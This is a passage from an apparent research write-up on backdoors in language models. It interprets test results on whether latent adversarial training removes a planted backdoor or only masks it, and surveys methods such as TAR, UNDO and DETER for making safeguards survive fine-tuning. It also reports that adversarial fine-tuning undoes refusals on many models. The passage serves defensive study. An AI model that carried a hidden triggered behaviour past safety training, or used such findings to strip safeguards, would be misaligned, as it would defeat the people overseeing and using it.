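| Head start of the backdoored model | 48 | 3 | 15 |

The head start compares the two models treated with LAT, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{5} + \frac{4^2}{5}} \approx 2.5 \text{ steps}$$

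In result A, the head start is $60 - 12 = 48$ steps, far more than chance could explain. The positive control learned about as slowly as the treated clean model, so the test can detect when a model lacks the policy. LAT has only masked the backdoor, and about four fifths of the learning was in place before retraining began.

Result B gives a head start of 3 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 9. This is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it, because a head start of several steps is still possible and a different optimiser might reveal a larger one. The other kinds of training could also show that the policy survived. If 10,000 mathematics examples raised the triggered response rate to 30% in the backdoored model but left it at 0% in every clean one, the policy must have survived, whatever the head start.

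In result C, the head start of 15 steps is too large to be chance, but the positive control, which never had the backdoor, has a head start of 16 steps. The positive control learned its ordinary behaviour from the treated backdoored model. Something about that behaviour seems to make the planted reply easier to learn, perhaps because, after LAT, the backdoored model was less firmly opposed to hostile answers than the clean twin was. The result shows no sign that the policy survived, but a tester without the positive control would have wrongly concluded that it had.

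### Could LAT be made to last?

If LAT turns out only to mask backdoors, developers might still be able to make the masking more durable. Several groups have trained models to resist later fine-tuning, though mostly to protect refusals or keep out hazardous knowledge. A version for LAT might minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

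where $A(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a short simulated fine-tuning run and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The model then has to withstand perturbations both now and after the simulated training. If each simulated run takes 50 steps, every real update costs at least 50 times as much. The defender also doesn't have the trigger, so the simulation can include harmless data or untriggered bad behaviour but not triggered examples.

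This approach has a poor record. TAR, which uses simulated attacks, resisted most fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' tests, but the model's score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12. The model treated with RMU and LAT scored 0.71. Hossain and colleagues tested refusals by attacking 21 models, including one treated with LAT and one with TAR. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%.

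*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best safeguards within dozens of steps. One likely reason is that each defence trains against only a narrow class of attacks. A backdoor repair would survive harmless fine-tuning more easily than a deliberate attack, and simulating harmless fine-tuning might be enough to make the repair last.

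Lee and colleagues offer a more drastic option called UNDO, which partly scrambles the weights of an unlearned model and then repairs the damage by distillation. The scrambled weights are

$$\theta_{\text{scrambled}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost. That is cheap compared with retraining but enormously expensive compared with LAT. On a model with two billion parameters, Lee and colleagues could afford only a brief distillation, and the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. A developer who already plans to distil a model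 into a smaller one could run LAT first at little extra cost.

Intervening during pretraining might give more resistance still. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of a model's pretraining data and also trained the model, throughout pretraining, to predict such text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, this one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. Since the model with filtering alone had never learned the material either, the extra delay must come from added resistance to learning it, not better removal. The method can't help a defender who receives a model that already has the backdoor.

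For a finished model, the most promising approach may be to adapt PAM, the repair method for image models that computes its updates at weights partway back towards the backdoored model. LAT's perturbations could replace PAM's reconstructed triggers. This would add much less compute than simulating whole fine-tuning runs, but no one seems to have published an attempt.
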